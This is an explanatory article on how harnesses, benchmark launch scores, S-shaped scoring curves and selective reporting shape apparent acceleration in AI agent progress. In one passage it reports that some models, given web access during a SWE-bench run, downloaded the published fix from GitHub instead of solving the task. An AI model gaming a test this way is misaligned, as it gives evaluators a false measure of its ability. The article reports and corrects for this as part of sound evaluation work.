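# How benchmark launch timing and selective reporting affect measured progress in AI agents

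## What agentic benchmarks measure and how progress is read from them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same work. Older benchmarks for language models mostly posed short questions with one answer each. In an agentic benchmark, a model takes many steps with tools (a browser, a terminal, a code repository) to finish each task, and its score is the share of tasks it completes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and forecasters extend the trend in scores to estimate what later models will do.

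Scores on agentic benchmarks have risen fast since 2024, and many readers take this as a sign that AI agents began improving faster. Whether they are right depends partly on what goes into a score and how analysts estimate the speed of progress from scores.

### One task and its score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real software bugs. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294, each of which had fixed a problem reported on the code-hosting site GitHub and made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the report, which averages 195 words, and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The human developers' patches change about 33 lines on average.

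In one task, a user of the documentation generator Sphinx had reported that an extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the report and the files that needed changing to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this work. The model found the right function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on. The task counted as unsolved because the code failed one of the project's tests, which runs the function with the setting off.

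A program applies the model's patch and runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, plus a median of 51 others that check whether the rest of the software still works. The patch scores zero unless it passes every test, even if it overlooks only one setting. A model can therefore improve considerably at this kind of work before its score changes.

### What a harness adds

When SWE-bench launched, it was not yet used to test agents. A search program picked files that shared words with the bug report, and the model wrote its patch in one go, without opening another file or running code. At one common input size, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, which is SWE-bench's launch score (the best score reported when a benchmark first appears).

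Seven months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let models work on the same tasks step by step. SWE-agent is a harness, or "scaffold", which is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries. This one offers search commands that return at most 50 results, a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that rejects changes with broken syntax. It also shortens old output to one line to save space in the model's limited input. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the tasks inside SWE-agent, compared with 1.31% using the search method.

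Yang and colleagues broke down the gain on a 300-task subset. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks with search alone, 11.00% as an agent with an ordinary command line, and 18.00% with the full set of SWE-agent tools. A little over half of the improvement came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from the design of the tools.

Differences between harnesses seem to have shrunk since. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that reported scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranged from 23.2% in one harness to 38.8% in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven current models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. They also ran the same model in the same harness a second time, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. Where their data could bound the gap between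 two harnesses, the bound was 2 to 5 points, and switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. However, the harness OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a harder benchmark. Across three models and three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Published scores sometimes differ more between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Liu and Han mention ten unchanged reruns on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the 9.5-point gap.

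If harnesses contributed most when they first appeared, that contribution falls in 2024, when agents are supposed to have started improving faster. This overlap makes trends harder to measure.

### From scores to a speed

Analysts usually measure progress by plotting the best score achieved so far on a benchmark against time. The slope of this frontier curve is the speed of progress, in percentage points per month or year. If the curve is steeper after some date than before it, analysts report an acceleration.

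How fast agents seem to have improved in SWE-bench's first months depends on how each score is dated, a choice the finished plot doesn't show. The launch score was 1.96% in October 2023. Claude 3 Opus, in a version dated 29 February 2024, reached 3.79% with the search method, a gain of about 0.4 points a month. SWE-agent reached 12.47% in May, a gain of about 4 points a month. By these three scores, progress sped up tenfold in the spring of 2024. But SWE-agent used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which was older than Claude 3 Opus. If each score is dated by its model's release, the 12.47% moves back to November, and the best score then stays flat until May. Both plots are accurate, but the first dates the whole agent, including its harness, and the second dates only the model.

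The choice of models can also affect measured progress. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI prepared the same data in four ways: keeping only models that beat every earlier one, keeping only the main numbered releases of three large companies, taking the best score available on each day, and drawing a straight line between one record and the next. It added the last version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when models gain no more over the year. The main conclusions held in all four versions, which is some evidence that they don't depend on this choice.

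Analysts also have to decide where to split the record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in its index of AI capability in April 2024. A newer Epoch AI analysis splits the same index in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models could more easily explain a break in September than one in April.

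Scores also depend on who runs the test. A developer testing its own model can choose the harness, the number of attempts and the spending limit, while an outside tester usually applies one set-up to every model. Small details of the set-up can invalidate a result. When Liu and Han left web access on in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. A frontier curve shows only the highest score so far, so a lucky run stays on it until a higher score replaces it.

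Someone has to choose which benchmarks go into a plot of progress. They can add a new one at any time, and they usually drop an old one once the best models score near the maximum.

### Why percentage points are not equal steps

All of this assumes that a percentage point reflects the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. Going from 5% to 15% and going from 50% to 60% both mean solving 229 more tasks on the original SWE-bench, but they may not reflect the same gain in ability. How much a model must improve to solve those 229 tasks depends on how hard they are compared with the ones it already solves. On the S-shaped curve that test theorists commonly assume, going from 5% to 15% takes about three times the gain in ability that going from 50% to 60% does.

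Two properties of a benchmark determine how its score changes with capability. Difficulty is the capability level at which a model is expected to score 50%. Discrimination, or slope, is how steeply the score rises as capability rises. When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a narrow range of capability, so a modest improvement within that range raises the score a lot. When the tasks run from trivial to very hard, the same improvement raises the score only a little.

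Liu and Han's results show how the measured gap between two models can depend on task difficulty. They separated the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had rated at more than an hour of work, from the remaining 447. In Claude Code, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 or 11 of the hard tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37, a gap of more than 55 percentage points. On the remaining tasks, the same models in the same harness passed roughly 70% and 94%, a gap of about 25 points.

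The second gap is smaller mainly because Opus 5.5 has little room left to improve on the easier tasks, where it scored between 93.1% and 95.1% depending on the harness. A much better model could add only a few points, and scores can vary by that much between reruns. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together, near the top of the scale, to be told apart. Progress on it then appears to stop whether or not the models are still improving.

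Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call that person 50% better. Benchmark scores are good evidence of which system is better, but poor evidence of how much better it is. This weakens claims of acceleration, which compare the size of one gain with the size of another.

### Two explanations of the rise

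The claim under test is that agents really did begin to improve faster around 2024 and 2025, and it has a plausible mechanism. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and developers then extended reinforcement learning to tasks with many steps and tools. Software suits this kind of training because a program can check whether the tests pass, and many agentic benchmarks also test software skills. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, but cautioned that all three are weighted toward programming and mathematics. Better models also raise scores when the harness is held constant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that the SWE-agent harness with added tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

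The rival explanation starts from how benchmarks enter and leave use. Benchmark builders want tests that current models fail. A May 2024 blog post, *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, recommended this approach and held up SWE-bench, where the top score was then 12.5%, as the example to follow. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) repeats the advice of Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a good benchmark when it launches. Scores that start this low have little room to fall. Once a benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one, where scores also start near the bottom. So at any given moment, scores are rising on most of the benchmarks people are watching.

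Benchmarks can saturate quickly in any period, with or without reasoning models. *Successful language model evals* describes how models saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE, two earlier sets of language tests, so quickly that researchers could no longer show big gains and people stopped using them. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 warns that scores can also grow faster than the underlying ability when builders make a test harder by removing the tasks a current model solves, because some of the remaining tasks are ones it failed by bad luck.

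A steady supply of rising curves does not by itself produce an acceleration, so the rival explanation requires something to have changed in 2024. Lewis proposes that the change was the arrival of reasoning models at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. If the new tests discriminate more sharply than the old ones, the same yearly gain in ability raises scores by more points, and the trend steepens even though the models' real rate of improvement has not changed. He calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive".

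Both explanations can be partly true, but a test that nobody could have fitted to reasoning models helps separate them. GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023, is one such test. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA scores spiked around o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, and that the test did not saturate until the winter of 2025. That favours a real jump, but it is weaker evidence about agents because answering GPQA's questions involves no tools. Scores on a single test can also spike when models happen to reach the level of ability where its scores rise steeply.

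## How steady progress can look like acceleration

An imaginary benchmark, with the pace of progress fixed in advance, shows how large a spike steady progress can produce.

### The S-curve

Suppose that one number, C, describes how capable the best model is, and that C grows by the same amount, g, every year. The benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a discrimination, a. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turn these quantities into an expected score, s, with a formula close to those that test theorists use for exams:

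s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A score of 1 means the model solves every task. The score barely changes while C is far below D, rises steeply when C is near D, and flattens again when C is far above D.

The formula becomes simpler in log-odds. The odds are the share of tasks the model solves divided by the share it fails, s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 5% has −2.94, and a score of 95% has +2.94. Rearranging the formula gives:

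log-odds = a(C − D)

C grows by g a year while a and D stay the same, so the log-odds grow by a·g a year, in a straight line. The score itself doesn't rise in a straight line. Its slope at any moment is:

ds/dt = a·g·s(1 − s)

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, but about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. The score therefore rises about five times as fast in the middle of the scale as near either end, even though capability grows at a constant rate. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same rule for a curve plotted against the logarithm of a time variable rather than calendar date.

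If the imaginary benchmark has a launch score of 5% and the log-odds grow by 2 a year (a·g = 2), then after one year the log-odds have risen from −2.94 to −0.94, which is a score of 28%. The score is 74% after two years and 96% after three, so the yearly gains are 23, 46 and 21 points. Someone who plotted the first two years would see the gain double and would probably report an acceleration. A year later the gain halves, and the same person might report that progress had stalled, but both reports would be wrong because g stayed constant.

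### A new benchmark every year

Suppose that builders launch one such benchmark every year and always aim for a launch score of 5%. To do this, they have to raise the difficulty each year by as much as capability has grown. The best scores would then look like this:

| Benchmark from | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Year 2 | | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% |
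| Year 3 | | | 5% | 28% | 74% |
| Year 4 | | | | 5% | 28% |
| Year 5 | | | | | 5% |

In year 5, the oldest benchmark has gained 4 points over the past year, while those from years 3 and 4 have gained 46 and 23. At any time, the old tests are flat and the newer ones are climbing, so an observer would see nearly the same pattern in year 4 or year 6. Comparing old tests with new ones can therefore make steady progress look like acceleration. A real acceleration would show up as a difference between benchmarks at the same age, for example if the year 4 test reached 40% after one year when the earlier tests had reached 28%.

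The number of launches also affects measured progress. With one launch a year, all the tests together gain about 95 points a year. If builders launch two benchmarks in year 4, the combined gain rises to about 118 points over the next year and 141 over the year after that before falling back, even though the models improve at the same pace throughout. Lewis observes that many new benchmarks arrived around 2024, and more benchmarks means more curves in their steep stretch at the same time.

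Charts look even more dramatic when researchers add back-filled scores, which are the scores of models older than the benchmark. On the imaginary benchmark, the best model from a year before launch would score 0.7%, and the best from two years before would score 0.1%. The chart would then run 0.1%, 0.7%, 5%, 28%, which looks like rapid acceleration, but the same four scores lie on a straight line in log-odds. Real data are less tidy because 0.1% of a 500-task benchmark is less than one task. The oldest models would usually score zero, which has no finite log-odds.

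### Why a steeper benchmark climbs faster

The time a benchmark score takes to rise from one level to another is the difference between them in log-odds divided by a·g, where a is the benchmark's discrimination and g is the rate of capability growth. The difference between 5% and 50% is 2.94, so the rise takes about 18 months when a·g is 2 per year. If discrimination is 50% higher and capability grows at the same rate, a·g is 3 and the rise takes about 12 months. The score then gains 46 points in the first year, compared with 23 on the original benchmark.

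If g rises by half and a stays the same, a·g is again 3, and the score follows the same curve. So a shorter climb could mean that models are improving faster or that the benchmark is steeper, and one curve isn't enough to tell which. Ho and colleagues faced the same problem when they fitted the formula to real scores. Multiplying every benchmark's discrimination by some number, and dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number, leaves every predicted score unchanged, so they set the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a discrimination of 1. They also warn that many benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead analysts, who don't know how steep the benchmarks are.

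The launch score also changes the climb time. With a·g = 2, reaching 50% takes about 28 months from a launch score of 1%, but only 13 months from 10%. Analysts who compare climb times without accounting for this could mistake a builder's choice of launch score for a change in the speed of progress.

Discrimination can rise for reasons unrelated to models, such as a narrower spread of task difficulty. Suppose each task has a discrimination of 1, but the tasks' difficulties vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 on the same scale. The benchmark as a whole then has a discrimination of about two thirds. If builders replace it with a benchmark whose tasks are all equally hard, discrimination rises by half, to 1, which would shorten the climb from 18 months to 12.

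Scores on agentic tasks may also rise more steeply because the model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose each task has ten steps, and an agent has the same chance of success at each step and can't recover from a mistake. An agent that gets 74% of steps right completes 5% of the tasks. If its log-odds of success on a single step grow by 2 in a year, it will get 95% of steps right and complete 63% of the tasks. On a benchmark of one-step tasks, the same growth in log-odds would raise a score of 5% to 28%. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so this example probably overstates the effect. Still, it suggests that moving from short questions to long tasks could by itself make scores rise faster.

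Lewis proposed this kind of mechanism for 2024. Whether it explains much of the real trend depends on how steep actual benchmarks are, which we can't calculate from the formula.

### Do real scores follow the curve?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. For five of these benchmarks, it reports how well three shapes fit the frontier curve: a logistic curve (the S-curve above, with an adjustable ceiling), a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S that levels off more slowly) and a straight line. It compares them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, but analysts usually treat a gap of less than about 2 as weak evidence for one shape over another.

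The logistic curve had the best AIC on GPQA Diamond, a selected set of the GPQA science questions, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The Gompertz curve had the best AIC on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and the straight line had the best AIC on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Most of the differences were small. An S-shaped curve was clearly better than a straight line only on GPQA Diamond, where the AIC gap was 12.9, and the straight line was clearly better on MATH, where the gap was 7.5. On MMLU, the logistic curve was better than the straight line by only 1.1.

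Each curve has only seven to ten data points, so it is unsurprising that the fits are not more decisive. The Gompertz fit also put the ceiling for HumanEval at 104%, which no model can reach. Krakauer's fits are therefore weak support for the S-curve as a general rule. His straight-line fits of scores by release date are stronger evidence for another part of the argument, that the number of points gained in a year depends a lot on the test. MMLU rose by 9 points a year and MATH by 34.

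None of Krakauer's five curves comes from an agentic benchmark. His data included SWE-bench Verified, but only 21% of his models had a score on it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) projects agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (computer security) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). But it assumes the S-shape from the start, and its forecasting method was chosen by testing it on six non-agentic benchmarks.

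Other evidence moderately supports this shape. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. SWE-bench Verified was one of the exceptions, where the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, an S-curve had an average error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for a straight line in the logarithm of time.

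Some curves are not S-shaped. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 frontier curves from language and computer vision benchmarks by shape. Of these, 460 grew continuously, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, as on PROTEINS, a protein classification test. Ott and colleagues suggest that a late jump might reflect a breakthrough.

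Sometimes the reason may simply be launch timing, because a single S-curve can take any of these shapes depending on how capable models are when the benchmark launches. On the imaginary benchmark, a record that starts at 0.1% stays nearly flat for two years and then rises sharply. One that starts at 28% shows strong growth, and one that starts at 74% flattens almost immediately. But steady progress can't explain a score that stays at 50% for years and then jumps, because the formula makes scores move fastest in the middle of the scale.

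*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the best models score about the same but well below the ceiling. It notes that a stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again after a major change in how models work, such as the arrival of reasoning models or models with tools. Such a change would be a real jump in capability, but in raw scores it could look much like the steep part of an S-curve.

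Researchers also disagree about whether capability itself follows an S-curve. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) finds that a model with S-shaped growth fits METR's data more closely than METR's exponential does. The paper concedes that this comparison isn't rigorous because its own model has more parameters, and it tests the fit only on the few data points used to build that model. If capability does follow an S-curve, the acceleration is real but temporary, because g did rise for a while and will later fall.

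### Telling the explanations apart

The first correction is to plot scores as log-odds, which removes the bend that the S-shape creates. On the early SWE-bench scores, this cuts the speed-up of spring 2024 from tenfold to about fourfold. Most of the remaining speed-up probably comes from the SWE-agent harness, which log-odds can't correct for.

Log-odds can also mislead near the top of the scale. Suppose that errors in the tasks cap the imaginary benchmark at 92%, the ceiling that Krakauer estimated for GPQA Diamond. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would see the log-odds grow by 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2 in the first three years, which looks like a slowdown. Small differences in score also matter more near the top. On a 500-task benchmark, solving one more task at 99% adds as much to the log-odds as five or six weeks of progress at 2 a year, compared with less than two days' worth at 50%.

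A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can make steady progress look like acceleration even in log-odds. Suppose that half of the tasks behave like the imaginary benchmark and the other half reach the same scores three years later. With steady progress, the overall score rises from 2.5% at launch to 14%, 37%, 50%, 64%, 87% and 98% over the next six years. The log-odds rise by about 0.5 in each of the third and fourth years, by 1.3 in the fifth and by 1.9 in the sixth. Anyone who tracked the log-odds only from year 3 would think that progress had become more than three times as fast.

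Comparing several benchmarks can help show whether the bend comes from the mix of tasks or from faster improvement in models. If the mix of tasks causes it, the bend should appear when models reach a certain score, which will happen on different dates for different benchmarks. If models began to improve faster, the bend should appear around the same date on many benchmarks, even if models' scores on them were very different.

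This check is much stronger when older and newer models run on the same tasks, because difficulty and discrimination stay fixed. A lasting change in the slope then has to come from the models, the harness or training aimed at the test. The remaining problem is that some tasks have higher discrimination than others. Epoch AI addressed this in its mathematics index by estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination, and growth in the index still accelerated.

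When only different benchmarks are available, analysts can multiply each climb time by the benchmark's discrimination, as long as the climbs start and end at the same scores. A benchmark with a discrimination of 1 that climbs in 18 months and one with 1.5 that climbs in 12 months both imply the same g. But analysts can't estimate discrimination well until some models have reached the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues note that the newest benchmarks mostly have low scores, from the flat part, and that their method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. The correction is therefore least reliable for the newest tests, where people are most likely to see an acceleration.

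Even after allowing for the S-shape, random noise can look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method, which looks for a date after which capability grows much faster, on simulated scores from models that improved at a constant rate. It wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the scores were and how long a period the method covered. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate, in combination with other evidence.

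## Launch scores, climbs and lifetimes of real benchmarks

The imaginary benchmark launched at 5% and gained 2 log-odds a year. Real benchmarks vary widely in both launch score and yearly gain. Comparing them requires first checking that each pair of scores comes from the same tasks.

### Eight agentic benchmarks

SWE-bench's launch score was 1.96%. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that ten months later, in August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the full set and 43% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of more self-contained bugs. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then released SWE-bench Verified, because some of the original tasks may have been impossible to solve. Verified became the usual reference point for coding agents. In a Hacker News comment, Ofir Press put the best score on Verified at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated. The 1.96% and 93.9% scores therefore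 come from different sets of tasks.

*WebArena* (2023) gives agents 812 tasks in working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. At launch, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them and people completed 78.24%. *AgentBay* (2025) reports that the best single agent had reached 61.7% by February 2025. Much of that gain came from better agents built on similar models. *WebOperator* (2025) lists scores from 15.0% to 53.0% for agents running GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Some later papers also use a different task set, such as the 165-task WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) prefers because many of the original tasks can't be done. Scores on WebArena-Lite aren't comparable with scores on the original tasks.

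*GAIA* (2023) has 450 questions that call for web browsing, tools and reasoning, in three levels of difficulty. Its launch score is usually given as 14.6%, for GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools). The researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question and called the result an "oracle" estimate, not one that others could easily reproduce. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists a score of 5.0% on the same private test questions for AutoGPT, an agent that ran GPT-4 without hand-picked plugins. The paper's own agent scored 25.9% in April 2024, but solved only 6% of the questions at the hardest level.

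Later GAIA scores often come from the 165 public validation questions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models in two harnesses on these questions, and the best result was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scored 64.2%, and GPT-5, released three months later, scored 62.8%. At GAIA's early pace, scores would have risen from 64% to about 81% in those six months. They may have stayed flat because of unanswerable questions, weak harnesses or a real pause in progress. With only 165 questions, each score is also uncertain by about 4 points.

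The newer benchmarks have shorter score histories. OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that more than a quarter of the tasks have flaws. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, and 62.7% in September on the harness it uses to compare developers' models. OSWorld 2.0, in which agents operate a computer, launched in June 2026 with a best score of 20.6%. WebChoreArena, a harder benchmark related to WebArena, started at 37.8%, and DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, started at 70%.

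The table lists the eight benchmarks by launch date. The last column gives the gain in log-odds per year between the two scores. A dash marks a benchmark for which the table has only a launch score.

| Benchmark and task set | Launched | Launch score | Later score | Months | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, original set | July 2023 | 14.4% (GPT-4) | 61.7% | 19 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, full set | October 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2) | 20% | 10 | 3.0 |
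| GAIA, private test set | November 2023 | 14.6% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 25.9% | 5 | 1.7 |
| WebChoreArena | 2025 | 37.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 3.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSWE | 2026 | 70% (GPT-5.5) | – | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% | – | – | – |

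The benchmarks from 2023 climbed by 1.4 to 3.0 log-odds a year, SWE-bench Pro by 3.9 and ARC-AGI-3 by 11.6. Log-odds turn an S-curve into a straight line, so this pattern is evidence that agents began to improve faster. Even if log-odds exaggerate gains near zero, ARC-AGI-3's climb to 62.7% would still have been almost 7 log-odds a year from a launch score of 5%.

The rest of the pattern depends on which scores are used. If GAIA's launch score is AutoGPT's 5.0%, its pace rises from 1.7 to 4.5 a year. SWE-bench Pro's pace falls when one tester applies the same set-up to every model. The best score on that version was 61.5% in September 2026, according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. That gives a pace of about 1.7 a year. With these two substitutions, GAIA, from 2023, climbs faster than SWE-bench Pro, from 2025, and the evidence for acceleration in this table comes mostly from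 ARC-AGI-3. A single benchmark can climb fast because its tasks are all about equally hard for models, as the formula for discrimination showed.

Testers can also change a benchmark without changing its tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environment and token limits (caps on how much text a model may process) in its own version of SWE-bench Verified. Models then scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI re-tested key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version. Combining the old and new results would show a jump in February 2026 caused by the upgrade.

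### Low launch scores by design

Benchmark builders aim for low launch scores. Press's target is 0.1% to 10%. El Filali and Bedar repeat that target and write that a benchmark is already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch. Chen recounts in *State of Benchmarks* that Press has also urged builders to think of tests on which systems would score −200%, meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still get zero.

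The preference for tasks that current models fail is older than agentic benchmarks. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks by 405 authors, required each new task to be one that current models couldn't fully solve, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. SWE-bench's creators didn't remove tasks that models solved, but they too wrote that a good benchmark has to stump existing models.

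Builders often miss the target. Of the eight launch scores in the table, only SWE-bench's and ARC-AGI-3's fall between 0.1% and 10%. The other launch scores from 2025 and 2026 run from 20.6% to 70%, higher than any from 2023. Eight benchmarks are too few to establish a trend toward higher launch scores, and the table leaves out many others, but such a trend is plausible. Greg Burnham said on an Epoch AI podcast that it used to be too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero, and that builders now have to be cleverer.

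Part of the difficulty is that models improve while developers build a benchmark. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, said on the same podcast that this happened with MirrorCode, which he developed with METR. In MirrorCode, an agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to rebuild the program so that it behaves identically. Adamczewski had planned a very hard test, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. They could rebuild, for example, a converter for formatted text whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI help would need several weeks for that task, though nobody had timed one.

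Suppose builders choose tasks on which the best model scores 5%, then spend six months finishing the benchmark. On the S-curve, the best score at launch will be about 13% if log-odds grow by 2 a year, and 28% if they grow by 4. Rising launch scores could therefore be a sign of faster progress, but they would also rise if builders took longer over each benchmark.

A higher launch score also means a shorter climb, as on the imaginary benchmark. At 2 log-odds a year, a benchmark that starts at SWE-bench's 1.96% takes 37 months to reach 90%. The climb takes 24 months from WebArena's 14.4%, 20 months from SWE-bench Pro's 23.3%, and 8 months from DeepSWE's 70%. If launch scores have risen gradually since 2023, then some of the shortening that people describe is due to higher starting scores.

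Low launch scores can also mislead because nobody has yet tuned prompts or harnesses for the new benchmark, a point shash42 raises in arguing against the rule. He writes that a benchmark wasn't hard if a few lines of prompting can saturate its scores. He wants builders to try to raise the scores before launch, so that they can find and remove shortcuts that lift scores without improving the skill being tested. Until they do, the first months of a climb probably reflect both progress in models and people learning how to run the test. SWE-bench's early record fits this account, since its first big jump came from a harness around a model older than the previous leader.

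Benchmark builders can still find tasks that models fail, but these are increasingly different kinds of tasks from the old ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says it no longer works to build benchmarks from text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can finish in several hours. It advises builders to drop at least one of these features, for example by using images, much longer tasks or problems that no human has solved. In one informal trial, Epoch AI's staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA kit, labelled them and asked models which step of the manual first used each piece. The top models scored around 40%. Comparing the lifetime of such a test with that of an older text-only one means comparing different skills as well as different periods.

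### Benchmarks that never reach the charts

Burnham recommends that benchmark builders release a small, difficult sample early and move to another project if models solve it. This is sensible advice for anyone with a limited budget, but it also means that tests on which models already do well tend to disappear before anyone can plot their scores.

DeepSWE is an exception that was released publicly, and it separated models well. The newsletter article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of its problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. One anonymous reader on Hacker News still thought that 70% at launch looked "pretty saturated" and asked why anyone would release such a benchmark. Burnham defends even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number.

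Leaving out benchmarks with high launch scores makes the typical curve steeper. On the imaginary benchmark, which launches at 5%, the best model gains 69 points in two years. At the same pace, it would gain only 29 on a benchmark that launches at 70%. If charts included both kinds, the average climb would look much smaller and more of the lines would be almost flat.

When a benchmark's scores start low and stay low, people stop running it, and its disappearance attracts less notice. Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, then the largest public store of AI results. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. To sort curves by shape, they required at least five entries over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. For most of the rest, nobody can tell whether the task was too hard, too easy or simply uninteresting.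 Researchers' attention was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

Chen writes that scores on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, stayed low for five years. For most of that time, it would not have belonged on a chart of fast-rising benchmarks. No agentic benchmark in the table has had low scores for that long, but agents are recent, and the 2023 benchmarks that people still discuss are probably those on which scores rose.

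These gaps can create an apparent acceleration only if they grow or shrink over time. Researchers have mostly forgotten the old benchmarks on which scores stayed low, but recent ones that will also stay low are still on the charts because nobody knows yet which they are. The remembered curves from earlier years are therefore steeper than a fair sample would be, so comparing them with today's understates any speed-up. Comparing how long benchmarks lasted overstates it, because analysts can only use the ones that have already saturated.

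### What studies of lifetimes measured

Ott and colleagues' study from 2022 is the larger of two systematic attempts to follow benchmarks from creation to abandonment. It reported that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation. To compare curves on different scales, Ott and colleagues divided each gain by the distance between a benchmark's first and last reported scores:

relative gain = (new score − previous score) / (last score − first score)

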